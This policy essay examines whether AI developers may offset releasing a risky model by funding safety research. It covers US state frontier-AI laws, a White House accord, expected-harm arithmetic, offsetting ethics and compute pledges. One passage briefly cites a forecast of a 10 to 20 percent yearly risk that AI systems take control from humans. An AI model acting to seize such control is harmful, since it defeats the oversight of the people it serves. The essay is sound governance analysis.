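New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same core template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Large developers must follow their own framework from | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
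| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act will require the largest developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a substitution clause could have the same effect as in California. The final amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York may still be stricter in practice. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that power extends to the content of frameworks, the office could forbid clauses that let a payment replace a safeguard.

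Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on what the auditor finds. The law therefore requires developers to pay for outside review, but the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, not whether its models are safe. An auditor who read the April company's extra sentence would check that the company had made the grant. The auditor might recommend a better policy, but would have no authority to block the release.

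Illinois also makes one payment a condition of deployment. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid a fee and filed a disclosure statement covering matters such as ownership, office addresses and contact details. The fee is the developer's share of the state's cost of administering the law. It doesn't depend on how dangerous the developer's models are, so it doesn't compensate for any risk.

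Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law as a substitute for compliance with its own if the state's emergency management agency has designated the federal law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must have substantially equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reports and independent audits. California allows a similar exchange for incident reporting alone. In both states, the developer takes on safety duties about as strong as the ones they replace, and a research grant could not match those duties.

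### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. A company can pay for the outside evaluation, as it can under the state laws. None of these layers requires a company to hold back a model whose risk is too high, so the accord contains no such duty that a payment could replace.

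A signatory that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. It may therefore also be hard to show that a signatory has fallen short. In practice, the consequences would be public criticism and perhaps complaints from the company's own board committee.

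The accord's signatories acknowledge that governments might later write its measures into laws or regulations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. SB 53 offers a quicker route to legal force. A framework under that law must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out best practices. If a signatory firmly committed to the accord's outside audit in its California framework, it would have to carry out the audit, and the state could seek up to $1 million if it did not.

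## How much compensation would equal holding back

None of these policies or laws sets an exchange rate between compensating actions and limits on deployment. A company that offered $50 million in place of a delay would have to work one out itself. A short calculation shows what it would need to know.

### A simple comparison

Suppose a developer has finished a model but needs *D* more months to finish the model's filter. Releasing the model with the unfinished filter would cause expected harm of *h* dollars a month. Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible losses. Holding the model back until the filter works avoids harm of

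*h* × *D*

Now suppose the developer releases the model at once and pays outsiders to research better filters. The research avoids harm of

*a* × *q* × *r* × *N* × *h* × *M*

The values in this table are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Expected harm per month from one developer's model | $10 million |
| *D* | Months of holding back | 6 |
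| *a* | Additionality, the share of the benefit that would not have occurred without the developer's money | 0.5 |
| *q* | Chance that the research succeeds | 0.2 |
| *r* | Share of the monthly harm that a successful result removes | 0.5 |
| *N* | Number of equally risky developers who adopt the result | 1 or 10 |
| *M* | Months for which they use it after it arrives | 24 |

Holding back avoids $10 million × 6 = $60 million. If only the funder adopts the result, the research avoids 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × $10 million × 24 = $12 million. If ten developers adopt it, the research avoids $120 million, twice as much as holding back.

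With ten adopters, the two options break even when additionality is 25 percent. With one adopter they never break even, because the research would avoid only $24 million even at 100 percent additionality.

Research can outweigh a delay because many developers can use its results, while a delay affects only one developer's model. If ten developers use a better filter for two years, that adds up to 240 developer-months of use. Even a small chance of a partial improvement on that scale can be worth more than six months of complete protection from one model.

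The monthly harm *h* cancels out of both expressions, so funding research prevents more harm than holding back whenever *a* × *q* × *r* × *N* × *M* is greater than *D*. A developer can therefore make the comparison without knowing how dangerous its model is, as long as the research addresses the same danger and the other developers are equally risky. The size of the grant is in neither expression, so fifty million dollars prevents more harm than five million only if it makes success more likely, improves the result, gets it to more developers, or keeps it in use for longer.

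Nobody knows the other quantities well either. If *a*, *q* and *r* are each half as large as the table assumes, research with ten adopters avoids $15 million, a quarter of what the delay would. If each is twice as large, it avoids $960 million. A company that wanted to release its model could plausibly pick values near the top of that range, and a critic could plausibly pick values near the bottom.

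Carbon offsets have a much firmer exchange rate. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) gives $210 a year as the price of offsetting an average American's emissions of more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about $15 a tonne. Sellers can quote a price because emissions and removals are both measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI developers have no common unit for the danger that a leaky filter creates and the danger that a research project removes.

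### Spending a limited safety budget

A developer that trusted the invented figures and expected ten adopters would fund the research before it considered a delay. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains the reasoning behind such a choice. In this model, a developer trades the safety of a deployment against its usefulness and will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness. People who want more safety can either find techniques that add more safety for each unit of usefulness lost or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. Refraining from deployment is among the measures that sacrifice the most usefulness.

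Suppose the six-month delay would cost the developer $300 million in revenue and the grant would cost $50 million. The grant would then avoid $2.40 of harm per dollar, compared with 20 cents for the delay. A developer willing to give up only $50 million should make the grant, and one willing to give up $350 million should do both.

The model works well if the developer is reasonable but rushed, for example because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. It also works if the developer cares less about safety but will make concessions up to a fixed cost, perhaps because valued employees might otherwise quit, and those employees choose the concessions. In both cases, whoever chooses the measures wants to reduce the risk, so they spend the money where it reduces risk most.

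Substitution works badly when a developer is responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them. A $50 million grant makes a good announcement, and few members of the public could tell whether its additionality was 50 percent or 5 percent, so the company might prefer the grant even if a delay would prevent far more harm. The post's writer thinks this situation is plausibly the more important one, and worries that motivation will be diverted into "safety theater".

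Even if the developer is sincere, the model only ranks purchases. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster describes a similar practice he calls moral triaging, in which a person who does not expect to fulfill all his duties starts with those that achieve the most for the least effort. Triaging does not make it permissible to leave the rest undone. Similarly, a developer with a fixed safety budget may be right to make the grant first and still be breaking its promise to wait.

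### What the calculation leaves out

#### Waiting for results

The calculation assumes that the developer will finish its filter in six months whether or not it has released the model. But release removes much of the pressure to finish. If the filter stays broken until the research produces a better one two years later, the early release causes $240 million of harm. That is twice the harm the research avoids, even with ten adopters.

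The benefit may also not last as long as expected. If new kinds of model make the result obsolete after 12 months, the research avoids $60 million and only just matches the delay.

#### A different threat

Suppose the grant pays for research into stopping cyber attacks, but the model's danger is that it helps people make biological weapons. Then *r* is zero for that danger. The research might still prevent more harm in total, but *h* no longer cancels, because the research prevents a different kind of harm. The developer would have to estimate both harms and decide how much disruption from hacked hospitals equals one death from a pathogen.

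#### Losses that nobody can reverse

An expected harm of $10 million a month could come from a steady stream of small frauds or from a one-in-a-million chance each month of a $10 trillion disaster, somewhat less than the lost output from Covid-19. The frauds are easier to compensate for, although the calculation gives both the same value. Fraud victims can get their money back. A better filter can also make up for this year's frauds by preventing next year's, but one that arrives in the second year of a pandemic doesn't help the people who died in the first.

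It is unclear what number to use for human extinction. If the loss has no upper limit, any chance of it makes the expected harm infinite, and the developer can no longer learn anything from the two expressions.

Future benefits may also come too late. The Redwood Research post predicts that AI companies will impose a risk of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year that AI systems take control from humans. If that is right, a two-year research project has a 19 to 36 percent chance of finishing after AI systems have taken control.

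#### Errors that go together

Multiplying averages can mislead when the quantities are related. A developer that misunderstands what makes models dangerous will probably underestimate the harm from its own model and also fund research that doesn't work. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be $2 million or $18 million, and research has a 35 percent chance of success in the first case but only 5 percent in the second. The averages are still $10 million and 20 percent, but research with ten adopters now avoids $48 million on average, down from $120 million, while the six-month delay still avoids $60 million. Holding back is most useful when the developer understands the danger poorly, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to fix the problem.

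#### Benefits lost through delay

Holding a model back also keeps it from people who would use it to write software or study for exams. If users would gain $4 million a month, the net benefit of a six-month delay falls from $60 million to $36 million, so funded research needs to provide less benefit to match it. If they would gain $15 million a month, the calculation favours releasing the model immediately without compensation. A promise to keep absolute risk below a limit rules out that conclusion, because it doesn't allow gains to customers to offset danger to others.

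#### Rivals who proceed anyway

If three-quarters of would-be attackers would use a competitor's model instead, the delay avoids $15 million of harm rather than $60 million. Competitors may also change their behavior. Karnofsky, for example, argues that they would treat one company's pause as an opportunity.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers racing to build a new AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance, and a disaster harms them all. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibria, the combinations of choices at which no developer would gain by changing its own.

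The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*<sup>α</sup> × *p*<sup>−θ</sup>

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its performance, and *A* is how productive its safety work is. The exponent α measures how quickly safety improves with spending, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is high, bringing developers' capabilities closer together leads them to cut corners. A leading developer that delays lets its rivals close the gap, so in such a race the delay avoids less harm than *h* × *D*.

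In the same model, a company that offered other developers cheap computing power as its compensating action could increase the risk. Performance depends on computing power through an exponent β. If the developers are identical and computing power becomes cheaper for all of them, the chance of avoiding disaster falls whenever θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance cuts its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16 percent, because the extra performance lowers the odds more than the extra safety work raises them.

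These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that developers cannot join or leave the race and that the prize for winning is the same however capable the winner's system is. The model therefore supports the claim that other developers' reactions matter, but a particular company can't use it to estimate how large those reactions will be.

### A payment or a fixed limit

A rule could set a price by letting a developer pay a fixed amount for each month of early release, or set a quantity by requiring it to wait a fixed time. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two methods of regulating under uncertainty in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

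In Weitzman's problem, a regulator doesn't know exactly what restraint will cost a company. If the regulator sets a price, the company waits until another month of waiting would cost more than the charge. If waiting turns out to be more expensive than the regulator expected, the company waits for less time under a price, but under a fixed limit it waits just as long and bears the extra cost. Both methods then get the length of the wait wrong, and the better method is the one whose error does less damage.

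The damage depends on how quickly harm and cost change as the wait gets longer, so in this example the months are no longer equally harmful. Suppose the regulator expects six months to be the best wait, because at that point one more month would avoid $10 million of harm and cost the developer $10 million. The regulator therefore chooses either a six-month limit or a charge of $10 million a month. Waiting then turns out to cost the developer $2 million a month more than expected. The table, again with invented numbers, compares a case where the benefit of waiting changes quickly with a case where the cost does.

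| | Harm avoided falls by $4m with each extra month; cost rises by $1m | Harm avoided falls by $1m with each extra month; cost rises by $4m |
|---|---|---|
| Best wait, given the true cost | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Wait under the fixed limit | 6 months | 6 months |
| Wait under the charge | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Loss from using the fixed limit | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Loss from using the charge | $6.4 million | $25,000 |

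In Weitzman's general formula, the advantage of a price over a fixed limit is

(σ² / 2*C*²) × (*C* − *B*)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost, *C* is the rise in cost with each further month, and *B* is the fall in the harm avoided. When *B* is larger than *C*, the result is negative and the fixed limit is better. A fixed limit therefore suits dangers where slightly too much exposure does serious damage.

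The harm from biological misuse may rise steeply as safeguards weaken. A filter that stops everyone except trained virologists leaves few possible attackers, but a slightly weaker one might admit thousands of amateurs. The cost of waiting may also rise steeply, if a seventh month of delay would let a competitor take most of the market. In that case, by Weitzman's result, a charge could be better than a limit. For catastrophic risks the argument for a limit seems stronger, since the harm from a successful attack could be far larger than any company's lost sales.

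Two further differences weaken the case for letting developers pay. Weitzman's charge works because it is high enough to make the company restrain itself, but a $50 million grant would not deter a company that expected to gain $300 million by releasing early. A company that can't pay for the worst outcome also has no reason to take into account the full harm it would cause.

### Whether equal harm is enough

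Suppose someone could show that the research would avoid exactly $60 million of harm, the same as waiting. Philosophers have argued over whether two such choices are morally equal, mostly in discussing carbon offsets, in which a person who emits carbon dioxide pays others to remove or avoid the same amount.

In *The public and private morality of climate change*, Broome (2013) divides the moral duties that climate change creates into duties of justice, owed to specific individuals, and duties of goodness, which require making the world better. Broome argues that a person's emissions do an injustice to the people they harm, but that the person can avoid this injustice by offsetting. *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, quotes Broome's reason from a 2012 book, which is that someone who offsets all their emissions does "no harm by emissions".

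Broome's permission is narrow because, according to *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*, he holds that people must offset their emissions even if they could do more good by doing something else. The claim that research avoids $120 million and a delay only $60 million is an argument about doing more good, so it would not satisfy a duty of justice to the people the developer's own model endangers. Broome thinks justice matters less for governments than for individuals, so a legislature might have more freedom than a company to accept a larger benefit elsewhere.

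#### Three baselines

Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a person can make a risky action permissible by also reducing risk. They imagine a boater whose motor releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, which adds one expected cancer death in a town downstream. If he also runs a machine that extracts 100 units, the town is as safe as if he had stayed at home, and Barry and Cullity think he has imposed no wrongful risk.

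They reject two variations. In one, the town has already paid the boater to extract the 100 units, so he cannot count the extraction against his own pollution. In the other, he pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then takes one himself. *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (Berkey, 2024) sets out the three baselines behind these verdicts. A set of actions must not impose excessive risk compared with any of them.

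| Baseline | The risk people would face if | What a developer could not count |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | the developer took none of the actions | Research that arrives too late for the people whom the release endangers |
| Moralized | the developer did only what it already had to do to reduce risk | Testing that it had already promised to pay for |
| Attributional | the developer took none of the actions, and the other party did not impose its risk either | Paying a rival to withdraw a dangerous model |

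The attributional baseline matters a great deal for shared research. Of the $120 million of harm that the research avoids with ten adopters, $108 million would have come from other developers' models. If making a rival's model safer counts as preventing a risk that the rival would have imposed, as it seems to, the funder can claim only the remaining $12 million, much less than the $60 million it needs. Sharing the results made research look better than delay, but it would then do almost nothing to justify releasing early.

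Berkey objects that this baseline is too strict. Suppose the boater could either extract his toxin for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay at home. Since the boater could take his trip permissibly by extracting the toxin, Berkey thinks the town has much less reason to complain if he pays Ned instead. But Berkey agrees that paying Ned does not justify the trip if no extractor exists, because the boater would then be using Ned's intended wrongdoing as an excuse for his own. A developer without a working filter likewise has no safe way to release the full model, so making other companies' models safer would not justify the release on Berkey's view either.

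#### The same people at the same time

An offset can leave everyone's risk unchanged and still change who gets hurt. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity compare this to shaking the bag in a lottery that picks one person to suffer a harm. Shaking the bag will probably change who suffers, but it raises nobody's chance of suffering. They think emitting carbon and removing enough of it at the right times is similar. They contrast this with the case of Greg, who pollutes one river and extracts pollution from another. This raises the risk for one town and lowers it for another, and Barry and Cullity do not see how the benefit to one town justifies the danger to the other.

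An ordinary offsetter can end up in Greg's position because carbon removal usually comes after the emission, and so may help later people while harming earlier ones. Barry and Cullity reply using Broome's estimate that the expected harm from a lifetime of emissions is about six months of lost life in total, spread over more than 1,000 years. If offsets lag by a year on average, the uncancelled harm is about a thousandth of that, or four hours. They think convenience or enjoyment can justify a harm this small. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) treats the delay as more serious, and suggests that it can increase the risks.

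The reply works for carbon only because a year is short compared with a thousand years. In the AI example, the unfinished filter causes harm for six months and the research may take two years, which would be too late to offset any of the risk to people during those six months.

John and colleagues think that even carbon offsetting fails. Weather is so chaotic that emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another changes where storms strike decades later, and some people die who would otherwise have lived. They compare different kinds of offset to the options of a man who drops a brick above a woman's foot. He could catch the brick, let it land and pay her hospital bills, donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or donate to UNICEF. On standard non-consequentialist theories, which judge actions by more than their results, only catching the brick can make dropping it permissible.

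For the April company, switching off all laboratory help is like catching the brick. The research grant is like the donation for bricklayers, since it prevents similar injuries to other people.

#### Doing both

Foerster adds that the good action in a moral offset must be one the person could have taken without the bad one. A grant usually meets this condition. With ten adopters, releasing early and funding research avoids $120 million of harm, but waiting and funding research avoids $180 million.

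Whether this makes the early release wrong depends on the moral theory, and Foerster doesn't choose between theories. On one version of consequentialism, an action is permissible only if it belongs to the best set of actions available, so the developer must wait and pay. Another version compares the action with what would actually happen otherwise. If the developer would give nothing to research after waiting, releasing and paying is $60 million better than waiting, and is therefore permissible. This conclusion is hard to accept, because the release is permissible only because the developer is unwilling to both wait and pay.

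A developer might answer that it can't both hold back the release and fund the grant, because revenue from the release would pay for the grant. John and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a traveller offsets a flight's emissions with money earned from that flight. They think such cases are uncommon, and doubt that these count as offsetting rather than choosing the lesser evil. The answer would also be unconvincing if the company could borrow $50 million or raise it from investors.

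Foerster separates whether an action is wrong from how much blame a person deserves. He thinks a sufficiently good action can outweigh the blame for a wrong one if it is motivated at least partly by concern for the people or animals it helps. A generous grant might therefore give people good reason to think better of the company, even though the company should have waited.

### When other people bear the risk

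The people who gain from a risky activity are often not the people it endangers. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2026) discusses this problem in environmental regulation, where a person who breathes a factory's pollution may get nothing from the factory. AI misuse could likewise endanger people who gain nothing from the AI.

Suppose a model has 10 million subscribers, mostly in rich countries, and the most likely target for an attack is a port city whose 5 million residents hardly use it. Releasing the model with an unfinished filter raises each resident's risk of death by one in a million, which adds five expected deaths. The developer also funds research that, starting two years later, will prevent ten expected deaths in other cities. Total expected deaths fall by five, and the subscribers get the model early.

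On Broome's account, the developer does the residents an injustice because nothing has cancelled the danger to them. On Barry and Cullity's account, it behaves like Greg. The theories Foerster surveys disagree. One that requires a person only to do enough good over a lifetime could permit the release, but one that requires treating each person as an end could not, because helping strangers doesn't change how the developer treats the residents.

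The answers change if the developer pays for outbreak detection and vaccines in the port city itself, and these lower each resident's risk by one in a million from the day of release. Each resident then faces the same risk as if the developer had done nothing. Barry and Cullity would find no added risk to object to, provided that the developer did not already owe the city this protection and the benefit did not come from restraining somebody else. They could still criticize the release, because they accept that an action can be wrong for reasons other than risk.

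John and colleagues would still object. They imagine a mercenary who fires bullets that will kill several people in a crowd, then throws them a bulletproof vest. The vest lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, yet she has still acted wrongly. So returning everyone to their original risk is not always enough. But unlike the developer, the mercenary intends to kill, and many moral theories treat intended deaths as worse than foreseen ones. A better parallel would be a factory that emits a toxin as a by-product and fits its neighbours' homes with air filters. Many people would find that acceptable if the filters worked.

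Philosophers also disagree about whether the risk or the eventual injury matters more. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that what we owe to people severely harmed by a risky but useful activity depends on which version of contractualism we accept. Contractualism is the view that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If the eventual injury matters, the developer may owe something to residents who die in an attack, even though it had kept every resident's risk level the same.

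### Harms with no practical offset

In a 2026 forum exchange, someone suggested that employees of AI companies could make up for their work by donating part of their salaries to safety causes. One objection was that nothing can offset building something that ends the world, and that many harms have no practical offset.

In theory, compensation could meet Barry and Cullity's tests. An extinction risk threatens everyone, so an action that lowered the same risk by the same amount at the same time would avoid Greg's problem of helping one group and endangering another. In practice, a research grant falls far short of this. If a release added a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction over six months, the developer would have to find an action that removed a one-in-a-thousand chance during those six months, would not have happened anyway, and did not consist of restraining others.

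People who accept offsets for small harms and reject them for the largest have to explain where offsetting stops. John and colleagues prove that the following five claims cannot all be true:

- at least one wrong action becomes permissible if the person offsets it by preventing similar harm to others
- some wrong actions are too serious for any offset
- if an offset exists for one wrong, then one exists for any wrong that is only negligibly worse
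- if one wrong is at least as serious as another, and that one at least as serious as a third, then the one is at least as serious as the third
- the seriousness of possible wrongs has no large gaps.

The conflict arises because a series of tiny steps connects a minor wrong that can be offset to arson in an occupied house. If each step preserves the possibility of offsetting, then the arson can be offset too. John and colleagues conclude that carbon offsetting fails to right the wrong of emitting.

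Someone who wants to keep offsets for minor harms can instead reject the third claim and accept a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. Such a cut-off is uncomfortable as a claim about morality but normal for a rule. Driving slightly above a speed limit is hardly more dangerous than driving at it, but the limit is still useful because drivers and police can apply it. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are similar cut-offs. A framework could accept payment for harm from a model below a threshold, such as extra spam, and refuse it for a model that can coach an amateur through making a biological weapon.

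## Paying for external research

Six things must happen before the April company's $50 million grant protects anyone. The company must hand over the money, or computing power of similar value. Someone must choose a research group that can use it. The researchers must get access to suitable models and find something useful, and developers must adopt what they find. Finally, the change must prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the grant would have about a 26 percent chance of protecting anyone.

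### From payment to lower risk

The first two steps usually take at least six months. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, which they and several philanthropists would fund. One of the named donors had not yet formally committed its share, according to a footnote to the announcement in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry body. For the second round, the fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the recipients in December 2025.

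The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and took seven months to award its first grants. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

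A developer can skip most of this wait by paying into a fund that has already vetted proposals. OpenAI did this in early 2026, when it gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money let the fund support more of the proposals it had already reviewed. But a developer that contributes after the vetting can't choose the subject of the research. The April company needs a better filter, while the Alignment Project supports work in fields such as learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One of its projects, at Stanford, aims to make the results of AI training easier to predict, which could be valuable for later models but wouldn't improve the filter.

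Access to models is harder to provide than money. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. The Alignment Project can offer its grantees cloud computing and credits for using models. To study the April filter, researchers would also need the company's permission to attack it thousands of times. They might need to see how it works too, which the company has good reason to keep from attackers.

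The AI Safety Fund gives some idea of how long external research takes to produce results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that the fund helped pay for two tests of whether models could assist dangerous work with viruses and bacteria. Researchers completed them in the first half of 2025, between 14 and 20 months after the companies announced the fund. These tests are useful, but they only measure the danger, and someone still has to build safeguards against it.

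Even if the research produces a more robust filter, companies might not adopt it, because it could block too many biology students or make every request slower and more expensive. OpenAI's announcement of its Alignment Project grant doesn't commit the company to using what the researchers find. The April company could promise to adopt any filter that passed an agreed test, but it couldn't promise that its rivals would do the same. Even if every company adopted the filter, attackers could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

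Suppose the April grant takes seven months to reach researchers, the research takes a year, and developers then need three months to install the resulting filter. The filter would arrive 22 months after the release, compared with the three months the company's own engineers needed.

### Forms a pledge can take

A developer can promise research money in several ways.

| Form | What determines the amount | Main weakness |
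|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | A figure the developer names in advance | It becomes trivial if the company grows fast |
| Share of revenue | The developer's sales | A developer that holds a model back pays less than one that releases it |
| Share of computing power | The chips the developer owns or rents | The developer can interpret the total and the schedule in its own favour |
| Pooled fund | Each member's contribution | No member can make sure the research addresses its own model's danger |
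| Prize | A reward for a stated result | Researchers have to finance the work before they can win |
| Triggered payment | A sum that falls due when a model shows a dangerous capability | Research starts only after the danger exists |

The amount pledged can vary greatly depending on whether it is a share of revenue or of profits. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. A pledge of 1 percent of revenue would therefore have produced about $350 million in 2026. A pledge of 10 percent of profits would probably have produced nothing, since OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши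 оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Pledging a share of revenue to research is an awkward substitute for limiting deployment, because releasing early increases the payment. If the April company expects $300 million from releasing early and has pledged 5 percent of revenue, the early release adds $15 million to the research budget. The company could then present the release as a contribution to safety.

Prizes put more of the risk of failure on researchers. The April company might offer $50 million for a filter that withstands 10,000 attempts by professional testers to get past it. It would pay only for a filter that worked, which is a better bargain than a grant for research that might lead nowhere. But if nobody won, the company would have released its model and paid nothing.

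Triggered payments resemble if-then commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on what a company should do if particular warning signs appear. It therefore recommends that companies commit to such responses, and a payment could be one of them. Staff facing a $50 million bill would also feel less pressure to deny that a model had crossed a threshold than Karnofsky felt at Anthropic when facing the prospect of a long pause. But the trigger would have to come early. If research takes two years, the payment should fall due when a model can help trained biologists, well before it can coach amateurs.

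Proposals for larger shares are older than most of the companies' safety frameworks. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

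Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, describes a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely, and would give that rival its resources. Amodei championed the clause while he worked at OpenAI and made it his main safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

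### Required shares of computing power

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that the US government set minimum shares of computing power for different purposes. In its main example, each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers. It would also have to use at least another 25 percent for safety research that it published, or donate that computing power to outside safety nonprofits. This would leave at most 5 percent for building more capable models.

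Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half of them to develop new models. Under the rule, 700,000 chips would serve customers and 250,000 would run safety research. The company could use the remaining 50,000 for development, a tenth of what it used before.

Raising the customer share to 100 percent would amount to a pause in building more capable models, because the company would have to leave idle any chips that customers didn't need. AI Futures Project recommends this version as a stopgap because a government could introduce it quickly. The pause would be incomplete, since a company might generate training data before the rule took effect and save it for later, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

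A company might also disguise development as customer service, for instance by letting another firm use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on records of customers' use.

The safety share has a different problem because safety research overlaps with capabilities research. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. An auditor would find it hard to separate the two, especially when the company understands the work much better. Under the proposal, the company would instead have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and share the improvement with its competitors.

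Publication would make some of the research less useful, because a company that had to reveal its code would not want to test safety methods on its most advanced systems. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to perhaps 25 percent once the publication rules work. In its forecast, it assumes that some safety spending would still advance capabilities, and treats the 25 percent spent on safety as if it added another 5 percent to capabilities research.

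AI Futures Project also concedes that fixed shares would slow development most while models were still relatively weak. The group thinks extra time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. It would prefer that the government eventually limit each company's risk directly, if reliable outside assessors existed.

The scheme doesn't let a company exchange research for permission to proceed. A company that donated a quarter of its computing power to nonprofits would still have to meet the 70 percent minimum, and the donation would not entitle it to release a model with a broken filter.

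### What developers have promised and paid

#### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

The largest early pledge was for OpenAI's internal research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Most of the attention went to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI planned to share the team's findings widely, so other developers might have benefited.

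OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to the promised amount and managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

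It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the exact terms of the pledge, because the terms were loose. One of Kahn's sources recalled that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, the New Yorker's figure would have been on track for the first year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that other teams' work counted.

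The pledge would have mattered less over time even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026.

OpenAI announced the pledge as an addition to its existing safety work and did not offer it in place of holding back a model.

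#### Two pooled funds

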